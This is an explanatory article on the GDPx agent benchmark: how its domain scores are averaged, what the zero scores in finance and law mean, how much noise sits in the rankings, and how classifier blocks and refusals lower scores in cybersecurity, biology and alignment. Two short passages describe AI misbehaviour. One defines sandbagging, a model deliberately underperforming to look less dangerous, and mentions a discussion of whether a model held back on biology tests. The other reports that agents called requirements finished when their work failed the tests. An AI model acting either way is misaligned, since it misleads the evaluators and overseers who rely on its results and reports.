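# GDPx results by domain, and what the zero scores in finance and law mean

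## What GDPx tests and how a domain score is calculated

GDPx is a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of hard professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law. SemiAnalysis, a research firm best known for its work on semiconductors and AI infrastructure, released it on 1 November 2026 and published results for newer models on 26 November. GDPx tests models as agents, which means they work through each task in many steps, using tools such as files, code and search, instead of replying once.

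Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12.0 out of 100, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Both results depend heavily on how SemiAnalysis grades each piece of work and averages the grades.

### Domains, partners and tasks

SemiAnalysis sorts the tasks into 11 fields of work, which it calls domains. They include quant trading, which is trading by mathematical models and which GDPx separates from finance. GDPx calls AI research and development tasks recursive self-improvement (RSI), since this is work that could let AI systems help build better AI systems. Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

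In the launch article, *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they chose the domains because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the strongest models earn a high return, not from the economy at large. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. So despite its name, GDPx does not weight anything by share of GDP, and an average over its domains is not an average over the economy.

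SemiAnalysis built the tasks with specialist companies it calls data partners. The benchmark's official site, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, lists 14 partners and 206 tasks, and names the partners for each domain. The last column below shows the weight of one partner's tasks in a model's overall score if domains count equally in the total and partners count equally within a domain.

| Domain | Data partners | Weight of each partner in the total |
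|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | 3.0% |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | 4.5% |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | 9.1% |
| Biology | LatchBio | 9.1% |
| Finance | Living Context | 9.1% |
| Legal | Chakra | 9.1% |
| Quant trading | Third Moment | 9.1% |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | 9.1% |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | 9.1% |
| Alignment | Fleet | 9.1% |
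| Software engineering | Datacurve | 9.1% |

In nine of the 11 domains, all the tasks come from a single partner. Living Context supplied the finance tasks and Chakra supplied the legal ones. If either company has an unusual idea of what makes a good test of the profession, no other partner's tasks reduce its effect on the score. The domains are also small, with an average of just under 19 tasks each (206 in total).

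GDPx tasks are hard by design. Kan and colleagues describe the problem of writing a finance or cybersecurity task that models like Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solve less than 20% of the time. They argue that making sure such a task is "hard for the right reasons" takes real expertise in the field, and that many popular benchmarks get their difficulty from unfair tasks. In the follow-up article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) present the low scores as the benchmark's most notable feature. They write that other benchmarks often debut with the top model already above 50%, which leaves little room to tell later models apart.

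The partners looked for work near or beyond the limit of the best models available, rather than sampling a typical week in a law firm or a chip company. A model could therefore do a great deal of ordinary legal or engineering work and still score close to zero on these tasks.

### From one attempt to the GDPx score

The calculation starts with single runs and ends with one number. The averaging probably works as follows, but the three attempts per task and the equal weights at each level are assumptions:

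1. A model makes an attempt, meaning one complete run on one task, and the attempt receives a grade. Some domains use binary grading: the task earns full credit if the work meets the pass condition and nothing otherwise. Others use partial grading, where the task earns credit in proportion to how much of it is right.
2. The model makes three attempts at each task. The average of the three grades is its score on that task.
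3. Task scores average into a score for each data partner, and the partners then count equally in the domain score, which runs from 0 to 100.
4. The 11 domain scores count equally in the GDPx score.

The grading rule is more certain for finance and law, the two domains with zero scores. Kan and colleagues state in the November article that both default to binary grading. They switched both to partial grading for an alternative leaderboard because the default gave too little signal.

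Written out on those assumptions, the score $D$ for one domain and the total are

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{t=1}^{n_p}\frac{g_{t1}+g_{t2}+g_{t3}}{3}\right)$$

$$\text{GDPx} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_{11}}{11}$$

where $m$ is the number of data partners in the domain, $n_p$ is the number of tasks from partner $p$, and $g_{t1}$, $g_{t2}$ and $g_{t3}$ are the grades, from 0 to 100, for the three attempts at task $t$.

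An invented example shows how much the first step can affect the score. A task has ten criteria, each a separate requirement that a grader checks the work against, and an attempt passes only if it meets all ten. A model meets nine on its first attempt, eight on its second and ten on its third. Its score is (90 + 80 + 100) / 3 = 90 under partial grading and (0 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 33.3 under binary grading. If the third attempt also missed one criterion, the partial score would fall to 86.7 and the binary score to zero. A binary zero can therefore mean that every attempt was nearly right or that every attempt was worthless, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

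The third step matters only for chip design and materials science, the two domains with more than one partner. If a model averaged 30 on Aria's tasks, 12 on Arcverex's and 0 on Ergodex's (these figures are also invented), its chip design score would be 14, regardless of how many tasks each company supplied. If one partner contributed five tasks and another twenty, each of the five would count four times as much toward the score as each of the twenty.

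The same thing happens between domains, since a domain with few tasks counts as much as one with many. A single task can contribute up to 0.9 points to the GDPx score in a domain of ten tasks, but only up to 0.3 in a domain of thirty.

### What a score of 12.0 amounts to

If the GDPx score is a plain average of 11 domain scores, Opus 5.5's score of 12.0 means its domain scores add up to 11 × 12.0 = 132 points. Kan and colleagues write that "basically every model scores exactly 0" in finance and law. If Opus 5.5 scores 0 in both, its average across the other nine domains is 132 / 9, or about 14.7.

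The two zeros also cap the total score. A model that did every task perfectly in the other nine domains but scored zero in finance and law would get 900 / 11 = 81.8. Scores in November 2026 are far below that cap. With two domains at zero, every model's GDPx score is 9/11 of its average over the other nine, so the zeros lower all totals by the same proportion and do not change the ranking. Finance and law would affect the ranking only if some models scored above zero there and others did not.

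A gain of ten points in any one domain adds 10 / 11, or 0.9, points to the total. A change in the grading rule can move a domain's score by much more than ten points. Suppose, for illustration, that partial grading raised Opus 5.5's scores in both finance and law from 0 to 40. Its total would rise by 80 / 11 = 7.3 points, from 12.0 to 19.3, even though the documents it produced were the same.

Several press reports mistook the 12% score for a success rate. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, states that Opus 5.5 succeeded at only 12% of the tasks. Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an article in The Decoder, makes the same mistake and concludes that the best models fail in the vast majority of cases. The mistake is easy to make because SemiAnalysis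 itself puts a percent sign after the scores.

A score of 12% doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the 206 tasks, or about 25. One reason is that each domain has equal weight, regardless of how many tasks it contains. Suppose a benchmark has two domains, one with ten tasks and one with thirty, and grades each task as pass or fail. A model that reliably completes all ten tasks in the small domain and none in the large one scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. A model that reliably completes ten tasks in the large domain and none in the small one scores (0 + 33.3) / 2 = 16.7, although both models complete a quarter of the tasks.

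Partial grading makes it even harder to read a domain score as the share of tasks a model can do, because a model that gets every task in a domain 30% right scores 30 without finishing any of them. Repeated attempts add to the problem. Under binary grading, a task that a model completes once in three tries counts as 33.3 in the domain average. A user who can check the results and discard the failures might say the model can do that task, but one who needs the work done unattended would probably disagree.

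So the total doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 completed more or fewer than 25 of the tasks. It is safest to read 12.0 as average credit, meaning that the model earned 12% of the available points, which are split equally among the domains.

### The overall rankings at launch and on 26 November

SemiAnalysis tested 20 models for the launch and compared 13 of them on the site, with the scores below. The last column shows the result for each model of the same division used for Opus 5.5 above, assuming that the finance and law scores were exactly zero.

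| Model | Developer | GDPx score at launch | Average over the other nine domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2 | 10.0 |
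| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Opus 5.5 led Carbon by 1.1 points overall, so a 12-point difference in a single domain would be enough to produce the whole lead. The choice of domains therefore matters, and SemiAnalysis also publishes a ranking that leaves out the three domains where safety classifiers sometimes stop a model from working. These classifiers are separate filters that block input or output that looks dangerous. The score does not include cost. According to Tamindir, Carbon cost about a third as much per task as Opus 5.5.

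There is also the question of how much of a 1.1-point lead is luck. Le Fil IA reports two criticisms of GDPx, without naming the critics: each domain has only a few tasks, and the test conditions differ from one model to another. The second is hard to assess without details of the conditions. The first allows a rough calculation. Suppose that every domain had the average number of tasks, 18.7, that Opus 5.5 stood at 14.7 in nine of them and at zero in two, and that it either always or never completed a given task. The standard error of its total, roughly the amount by which the total would typically shift if the partners had written a different set of equally hard tasks, would then be

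$$\frac{1}{11}\sqrt{\frac{9 \times 0.147 \times 0.853}{18.7}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points on the 100-point scale. Partial credit would bring this down. All models also face the same tasks, so a comparison between two of them is probably steadier than either score is alone. Even so, a gap of about one point is thin evidence that one model is better than another at this kind of work, and the neighbouring places in the middle of the table, where three models sit within 0.3 points of each other, carry almost no information.

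The gaps that opened during November are much larger. Kan and colleagues report that by the 26th, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4. Gemini 4 Carbon, still at 10.9, had fallen from second place to fifth, just ahead of Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in sixth with 10.1. Carbon was the best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies held the first four places. If Opus 5.5's score also stayed the same, it must have been third or fourth.

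GPT-6.2 Astra's score is twice GPT-6 Astra's 9.6, and Fable 5.2's is nearly twice Fable 5.1's 8.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's domain scores add up to about 212, against 106 for GPT-6 Astra. If it still scored zero in finance and law, its average over the other nine domains would be 23.6. That average could come from steady progress in every domain or from very large gains in a few. Kan and colleagues had already noted at launch that the leading models' scores varied markedly between domains.

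## Results in software, chips, hardware, materials, AI research and trading

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in three of these six domains, GPT-6 Astra in two and Gemini 4 Carbon in one. Kan and colleagues name the leaders in the launch article's text but put the scores in charts, and they describe how large the lead was only for software engineering and RSI. The scores for these six domains were not available, so the table lists the leaders without their margins. The number of tasks in each domain and the grading rules were also unavailable.

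| Domain | Leader at launch | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Gemini 4 Carbon | Narrow |
| Chip design | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not available |
| Hardware design | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not available |
| Materials science | GPT-6 Astra | Not available |
| Recursive self-improvement | GPT-6 Astra | Clear |
| Quant trading | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not available |

Kan and colleagues plot 13 models by domain on the benchmark's site, using a scale marked up to 40. A chart's scale usually ends near its highest value, so probably no model scored much above 40 in any domain. Even the top-scoring models in the table seem to have missed more than half of the available credit.

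First place in a single domain is weaker evidence than first place overall. In a domain with 19 tasks, about the GDPx average, one task is worth 5.3 points, and a ten-point lead amounts to roughly two tasks. If such a domain uses binary grading and three attempts per task, one more successful attempt adds 1.8 points. For a model that scores 20 there, and that always or never completes a given task, the standard error is

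$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{19}} \approx 0.092$$

or about 9 points, four times the rough figure for Opus 5.5's total. A clear lead can survive that much noise, but a narrow one could easily reverse with a different set of tasks.

The launch leaderboard that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment is close to a combined ranking for these six domains, because finance and law add almost nothing to its scores. OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of its top places. Kan and colleagues consider Carbon the only other model in the same range as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they place the open-weight models and those from SpaceXAI and Meta well behind. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was fourth in the full ranking with 9.0, so it probably earned much of that score in the three excluded domains.

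### Software engineering

Datacurve, a startup, supplied all of GDPx's software tasks. Datacurve's description of those tasks was not available, but its public test of coding agents, DeepSWE, gives some idea of how the company works. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve writes the tasks from scratch and never adds the solutions to the public projects, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers during training. The agent works alone in an isolated environment without internet access. A program hand-written for each task then checks how the changed software behaves.

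Checking behaviour is fairer than comparing the agent's code with a reference solution, because most programming problems have many correct solutions. If a task asks for code to export a table as a text file, including entries that contain commas, the checking program can run the export, read the file back and compare the two tables. How the agent named its functions and where it put them don't affect the result. In *DeepSWE*, a talk on behalf of Datacurve, Shi (2026) presents the benchmark as a test of sustained engineering work that shows how agents explore a project, omit requirements and test their own changes.

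GDPx's software tasks are probably harder than DeepSWE's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already scored 70% on DeepSWE when Datacurve released it in May 2026, as VentureBeat reported, and several generations of models have come out since. GPT-5.5 led the next model by sixteen points. With 113 tasks, the standard error of a 70% score is about 4 points by the same calculation as above, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a lead of that size, though it could easily explain Carbon's narrow lead on GDPx.

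VentureBeat also reports that the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark from the data company Scale AI, but far apart on DeepSWE. GDPx might likewise have shown a different gap between models, or a different winner, if its software tasks had come from another company.

### SWE-CoWork: passing tests and finishing the job

DeepSWE-style software tasks give the agent the requirements. In a company, an engineer often has to collect them from other people first. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that Xinping Lei and colleagues published on 15 November 2026, tests this step too. As Faisal (2026) describes in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Lei and colleagues placed 11 models in a simulated software company and gave them 101 assignments, each in a different code repository. The assignments cover 11 programming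 languages and 12 application areas. In each assignment, the information the agent needs is scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflicts.

The two leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixed the problem, but they fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

These two figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If an assignment had $k$ tests and an agent passed each one independently with probability 0.63, it would pass all of them with probability

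$$0.63^k$$

For six tests that comes to 6%. An agent can therefore get most of the work right and still almost never finish.

The failures in SWE-CoWork are not independent, though. In another experiment, Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, so that neither had to ask anyone. Their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of completed assignments didn't change. In the simple calculation above, which assumes independent failures, a rise from 63% to 79% would lift full completion with six tests from 6% to 24%. The extra passes must therefore have come mostly in assignments where the agent still failed something else.

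Lei and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the whole sequence of collecting requirements, reconciling them, writing the change and checking it. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that most assignments contain one or two requirements too hard for current agents, however well informed. Faisal gives figures for the separate steps, and agents fall short at several of them. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. Agents' work failed the tests for 31% of the requirements they reported as finished.

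The gap between 93% and 64% may partly reflect how the simulated colleagues work. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a paper on a related benchmark that places AI agents in a simulated organisation, notes that SWE-CoWork's colleagues answer questions that supply enough context. An agent that asks the right person a vague question might therefore learn little. A real colleague might be just as unhelpful, but could also ask what the agent means or volunteer something it didn't think to ask. If a simulated colleague wrongly withholds a requirement, the agent loses credit for a fault in the test. *CoworkerBench* compares benchmarks on whether they measure how often simulated people depart from their instructions, or ever put real people in the role.

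SWE-CoWork's 8% can't be converted into a GDPx software score, because it is the percentage of assignments finished, while a GDPx domain score is average credit. The tasks may also be difficult for different reasons. Much of SWE-CoWork's difficulty comes from communication, while Datacurve's GDPx tasks, if they resemble DeepSWE, describe the work clearly and are difficult because of the engineering. A model could therefore do well on one kind of task and poorly on the other.

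Stripe Evals, a test from the payments company Stripe, asks coding agents to build payment integrations without any simulated colleagues. Faisal reports a similar gap there, with an average score of 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passing every required check. So communication can't be the only reason that agents leave software work unfinished.

### Chip design and hardware design

Opus 5.5 led in both chip design and hardware design. Aria, Arcverex and Ergodex supplied the chip design tasks, and Beautiful Machines supplied all of the hardware design tasks. None of the four companies' task descriptions were available, so it is unclear whether one general strength or two unrelated ones explain the results, and whether Opus 5.5 led on the tasks from all three chip design partners.

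A digital chip usually begins as code that describes what its circuits should do. Engineers simulate that code to find errors, and software then turns it into a physical layout that must meet targets for speed, area and power. Each stage produces measurable results, so an agent can change a circuit, run the tools, read the results and try again.

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its models to optimise circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. OpenAI calls the improvements expert-level. The company has applied the same approach to hardware from the chip maker AMD. The models also improved processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor carries out.

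OpenAI's results are compatible with a low GDPx chip design score. An engineer optimising a circuit can run a model many times and keep the best version that passes the checks. The failed versions only use computing time, but in GDPx they lower the score because it averages over attempts. OpenAI also chose which projects to write about, and the engineers started from working designs. GDPx's partners picked tasks because the strongest models usually fail them.

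The OpenAI article also describes a test, closer to a benchmark task, in which a model has to design a RISC-V core from a specification. An agent that optimises a finished circuit can always go back to the version that worked, but a model that starts from a specification has no working design to return to, so an early mistake, such as a misread instruction, can spoil everything built on it.

GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI features in this work, did not win GDPx's chip design domain. This doesn't count against OpenAI's results, since the company reports no comparison with Opus 5.5 on the same circuits. But success on a company's own chips doesn't show how a model ranks against others.

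### Materials science and AI research

GPT-6 Astra had the best score in materials science, where ValenceForge and Emulated supplied the tasks. As with hardware design, neither the task descriptions nor the size of the lead was available. Materials science ranges from predicting a compound's properties to planning how to make it in a laboratory, and a benchmark could test one without the other. It is therefore hard to tell from this result which parts of a materials scientist's job GPT-6 Astra could do.

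Kan and colleagues write that GPT-6 Astra won the RSI domain "convincingly". Extrapolate supplied all of the tasks, but its description of them was also unavailable, so other evidence on AI research is the best guide to what such a score could mean.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's own researchers use agents, how they divide their time, how much code changes and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. On complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training, they failed 75% of the time.

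A single field can contain both tasks that agents usually complete and tasks they usually fail, so the average score depends on the mix. These agents would score 52 (0.5 × 79 + 0.5 × 25) on a test split evenly between training-run checks and inference coding, but about 30 if only one task in ten were a training-run check. GDPx's partners were looking for hard tasks, so the RSI domain presumably contains few tasks that agents already do well. A low RSI score is therefore not evidence that agents contribute little to AI research.

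Researchers also use agents on a larger scale than a benchmark does. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, while the cost chart on GDPx's site runs from $1 to $50 per task. At $50 each, $23,000 would pay for 460 attempts. A researcher with that budget can run many agents at once and discard most of what they produce, if someone can tell which results are good. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

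### Quant trading

Quant trading is a separate domain from finance in GDPx, with its own data partner, Third Moment. Opus 5.5 won it at launch. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, and some summaries have mistakenly grouped trading with them, perhaps because it is part of the financial industry.

Grading is unusually difficult in this field. A trader usually tests a strategy with a backtest, which applies the strategy's rules to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. One common measure of the result is the Sharpe ratio,

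$$S = \frac{\bar{r} - r_f}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the strategy's average yearly return, $r_f$ is the return on a safe asset and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the strategy's yearly returns. Many investors would consider a ratio of 1 good and a ratio of 3 exceptional.

An agent can reach a Sharpe ratio of 3 without discovering anything. A strategy with no real advantage has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over a single year varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1. If an agent tests ten unrelated strategies like this on the same year of prices, the best will have a measured ratio of about 1.5 on average. The best of a hundred will average about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Agents make this problem worse because they are good at trying many variations quickly.

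*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system built to prevent this. A language model proposes trading rules in a fixed format, and ordinary code that the model can't alter accepts or rejects them. The code divides past prices by date into three parts: one for finding strategies, one for confirming them, and a holdout that it opens only once. Among other conditions, a strategy must make money after trading costs, survive higher costs than expected and perform consistently from year to year.

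Most of the ideas Zhang tested failed, and only two results met the standards set in advance. One strategy would have looked like a great success if testing had stopped before the holdout. Its Sharpe ratios were near 3 in both earlier stages but fell to 0.26 on the holdout.

The meaning of Opus 5.5's win depends on how Third Moment deals with this, but that information was not available. If the tasks reward high returns on prices the agent can see, a good score could reflect little more than persistent searching. If the agent is scored on prices it can't see, a good score would be better evidence that Opus 5.5 can find strategies that keep working. The tasks might also have definite answers, such as the price of a contract or an error in a trading model, in which case the score has little to do with making money.

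### What the 26 November models changed

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall with 19.3, even though Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. This is possible because software is only one of 11 domains. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 2.9 points overall, or about 32 points summed across the domains. If it trailed Fable 5.2 by 20 points in software, it would need a combined lead of about 52 points in the other ten domains. If both models scored zero in finance and law, that lead would average 6.5 points across the remaining eight.

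The improvement over GPT-6 Astra must also have come largely from outside software, unless the older model was even weaker at software. Raising the overall score from 9.6 to 19.3 takes about 107 more points summed across the domains. If software, finance and law contributed none of them, the other eight domains rose by an average of 13 points each. Part of that rise may come from cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where changes to a model's safeguards can alter its score.

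OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led Datacurve's earlier software test, DeepSWE, by sixteen points in May, but in late November OpenAI's strongest public model did poorly on the software tasks Datacurve wrote for GDPx. OpenAI's newer models may have become weaker at software relative to competitors, or the GDPx tasks may call for different skills. A high DeepSWE score for GPT-6.2 Astra would favor the second explanation, and a low score would favor the first.

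Many users disagree with Kan and colleagues' ranking. On social media, people criticised GPT-6.2 Astra and praised Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which some called the best model in the world, though it ranked sixth on GDPx. Kan and colleagues argue that most of these users don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference. They think users are judging how pleasant a model is to work with, and that OpenAI's newest models are very unpleasant. They attribute this to heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and to poor examples in the stage of training where a model learns by imitation.

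The software result suggests another explanation. People who post about new models probably use them for programming more than for materials science or chip design. If so, they're judging GPT-6.2 Astra in one of its weakest domains, and a low opinion of it could be accurate for their work. GDPx's overall ranking and the users' ranking could then both be right, because software counts for much more in the users' ranking.

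Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly won software engineering at launch, but by 26 November Kan and colleagues considered Google's models decisively behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic in almost every domain. Information on which model led in software at that point was not available.

By late November, OpenAI also offered the best score at nearly every price, except at the low end, where DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did. At launch, Opus 5.5 was the best choice for buyers willing to pay the most, OpenAI's models were the best value in the middle, and DeepSeek competed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna among the cheapest models. This comparison uses the average over all domains, so it could mislead a buyer who mainly needs software engineering.

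### Why no model leads everywhere

In the launch results, Carbon also had the best score in biology and Muse Wonder Full had the best in cybersecurity, two domains outside these six. Kan and colleagues name a winner in eight domains, which models from four companies shared, and none of them won more than three.

Some of this unevenness would appear even if the leading models were equally capable, because each domain has about 19 tasks and chance alone can move a score by several points. A model that leads three domains by small margins may not be better than the others in any of them.

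But Kan and colleagues also found that models from the same family sometimes score high and low in the same domains. Random variation between attempts wouldn't produce that pattern, because it would affect each model separately. Developers often train related models on much of the same material and improve them with similar methods, so one would expect the models to share strengths. For example, if a company has built many training exercises around circuit design, several of its models are likely to benefit.

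Similar profiles could still come from the other kind of luck, the choice of tasks. Two related models may both do well in a domain because it happens to contain three tasks that suit their training, and both might score lower if the partner wrote new ones. Only more tasks, preferably from more than one partner, could show whether a family is strong in a whole field.

A company that can choose a different model for each kind of work benefits when models have different strengths. Suppose one model scores 30 in chip design and 10 in materials science, and another scores 10 and 30. Each averages 20, but a company that sends each task to the better model gets 30 in both. The best single model's GDPx score therefore understates what current models can achieve in combination.

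## Cybersecurity, biology and alignment: failing a task or refusing it

In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, a model can score zero on a task it never attempted. AI companies restrict their models' help with work that could cause serious harm, and some of GDPx's tasks in these domains trigger those restrictions. A low score could mean the model is weak, its safeguards are strict, or both.

### Failed, blocked or declined

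A model that scores zero on a biology task may have attempted it and got the wrong answer. A safety classifier may also have blocked the request before the model saw it, or stopped the work partway through. Or the model may have declined the task because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. GDPx gives no credit in any of these cases, but only the wrong answer is direct evidence about the model's ability.

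Kan and colleagues write that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have "sandbagged" overall scores because of their safety classifiers, but in AI safety, sandbagging usually means that a model deliberately performs below its ability, for instance to look less dangerous in a test. Mowshowitz (2026) uses the word that way in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* when discussing whether GPT-6.2 Astra held back on OpenAI's biology tests. A model that is blocked by a filter or openly declines a task isn't pretending to be less capable than it is.

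Telling a refusal from a failure requires checking the record of the attempt. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at LatchBio, GDPx's biology partner, did this for a set of biology tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They identified blocks by the standard message or code that each AI provider's system returns, and used a second AI model to check the remaining records for refusals by the agent. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another biology benchmark for agents, counts an attempt as a refusal if the provider's system returns a refusal error, or if the agent cites safety concerns and submits only part of an answer or none. Under that rule, an agent that submits a poor answer without comment has failed, so sandbagging would look like inability.

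Blocking an attempt also hides what the model would have done. On the legitimate tasks in Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark, a filter blocked 40% of attempts by GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, and the model itself declined 4%. If only the other 60% reached the model, it declined about 7% of those (4 / 60). It might have declined many of the blocked tasks too, since those probably looked the most dangerous.

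Long tasks give a filter more chances to intervene, and a single refusal partway through can make the whole task fail. If a classifier had a 2% chance of stopping an agent at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one block in 30 steps would be

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

A filter that rarely interrupts a short conversation could therefore stop nearly half of an agent's long tasks.

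### Results in the three domains

The table gives the leaders that Kan and colleagues name in their two articles.

| Domain | Leader at launch | Leader on 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full, by a clear margin | Not available |
| Biology | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Alignment | Not available | Not available |

Kan and colleagues use the cybersecurity win by Meta's Muse Wonder Full as an example of how much safety classifiers matter when choosing a model. Security work is hard to filter because someone looking for flaws in their own company's software does much the same things as an attacker. The model may have won because it faced fewer restrictions, because it is better at security, or both. Refusal counts would help settle this, but they were not available.

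The most capable models may also be the most restricted. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes them as the company's most capable released models for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates both "Critical" for cyber capability and says it gave them its strongest safeguards yet. A developer has good reason to restrict a model in a field where it finds the model unusually dangerous. If other developers do as OpenAI did, a ranking that counts refusals as failures could put a stronger model below a weaker one.

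Kan and colleagues think refusals probably explain both of Google's wins in biology. They attribute Carbon's lead at launch to weaker classifiers, and Neon's lead in late November to more refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Wintermute and colleagues provide some outside support for this. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software through which it uses tools. Refusal rates on legitimate tasks, which they adapted from published research, ran from 7% to 74%, and Anthropic's Opus models had the highest. Most combinations refused these tasks more often than they refused another set that concealed a real hazard. Across models, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react mainly to wording. If so, the vocabulary of a harmless GDPx biology task might trigger a block. The models they tested, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5,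 were older than those in GDPx, and the exact rates may have changed since.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also do well in biology when refusals don't count. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of that model under several safeguard settings. With the biology classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, far above the median human expert. Opus 5.5 scored in the same range. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores. No comparison with Carbon or Neon was available, and answering questions is different from completing a long task. The result therefore doesn't prove that Google's models would lose their lead if no model refused.

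Carbon also leads a separate LatchBio benchmark of 64 biology evaluations. In LatchBio's *Researching and Improving AI Agents for Biology*, it passes 30.2%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 18.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 17.7%. This makes it less likely that Carbon won GDPx's biology domain because the tasks happened to suit it, although the same company wrote both sets. The result is little help in telling whether Carbon refuses less often or is better at biology, because either would tend to put it ahead on both benchmarks.

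Little information about alignment was available. Kan and colleagues list it among the domains where classifiers sometimes intervene, but they don't name a leader. One likely reason for the blocks is that alignment researchers often provoke bad behaviour in a model to study it, which a classifier could mistake for misuse. The domain presumably measures skill at alignment research. If so, a high score wouldn't show that the model itself behaves well.

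### The launch ranking without these domains

The table compares the full launch ranking with the ranking that leaves out the three domains. Kan and colleagues describe only the general order of the second ranking. The middle column gives each model's place among the 13 models compared on the GDPx site.

| Developer | Places in the full ranking | Position without the three domains |
|---|---|---|
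| Anthropic | 1st, 5th and 7th | Generally at the top |
| OpenAI | 3rd, 6th and 11th | Generally at the top |
| Google | 2nd and 8th | Carbon is close to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Meta | 4th and 9th | Well behind |
| SpaceXAI | 12th | Well behind |

Whether GPT-6 Astra overtook Carbon was not available, but Muse Wonder Full dropped from fourth place to well behind the leaders.

A made-up split of the points shows how this can happen. Muse Wonder Full's 11 domain scores add up to 99 points, an average of 9.0, and Opus 5.5's add up to 132, an average of 12.0. Suppose Muse Wonder Full earned 60 of its points in the three domains and Opus 5.5 earned 20. Over the other eight domains, Muse Wonder Full would average 39 / 8 = 4.9 and Opus 5.5 would average 112 / 8 = 14.0. The gap between their averages would grow from 3.0 points to 9.1.

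Kan and colleagues were pleased that the shorter ranking agrees with their own impression of the models. But leaving out a domain removes the effect of skill as well as the effect of refusals. If Muse Wonder Full is the best model at security work, it gets no credit for that in the shorter ranking. The shorter ranking also doesn't show how good Opus 5.5 would be at biology without its classifiers, because it leaves out biology.

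### What changed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

By late November, Kan and colleagues had found that GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers were weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, but that the new model itself declined tasks the old classifiers had blocked. A task scores zero whether a classifier blocks it or the model declines it. So unless GPT-6.2 Astra declines far fewer tasks than the old classifiers blocked, the weaker classifiers probably explain little of the rise in OpenAI's GDPx score.

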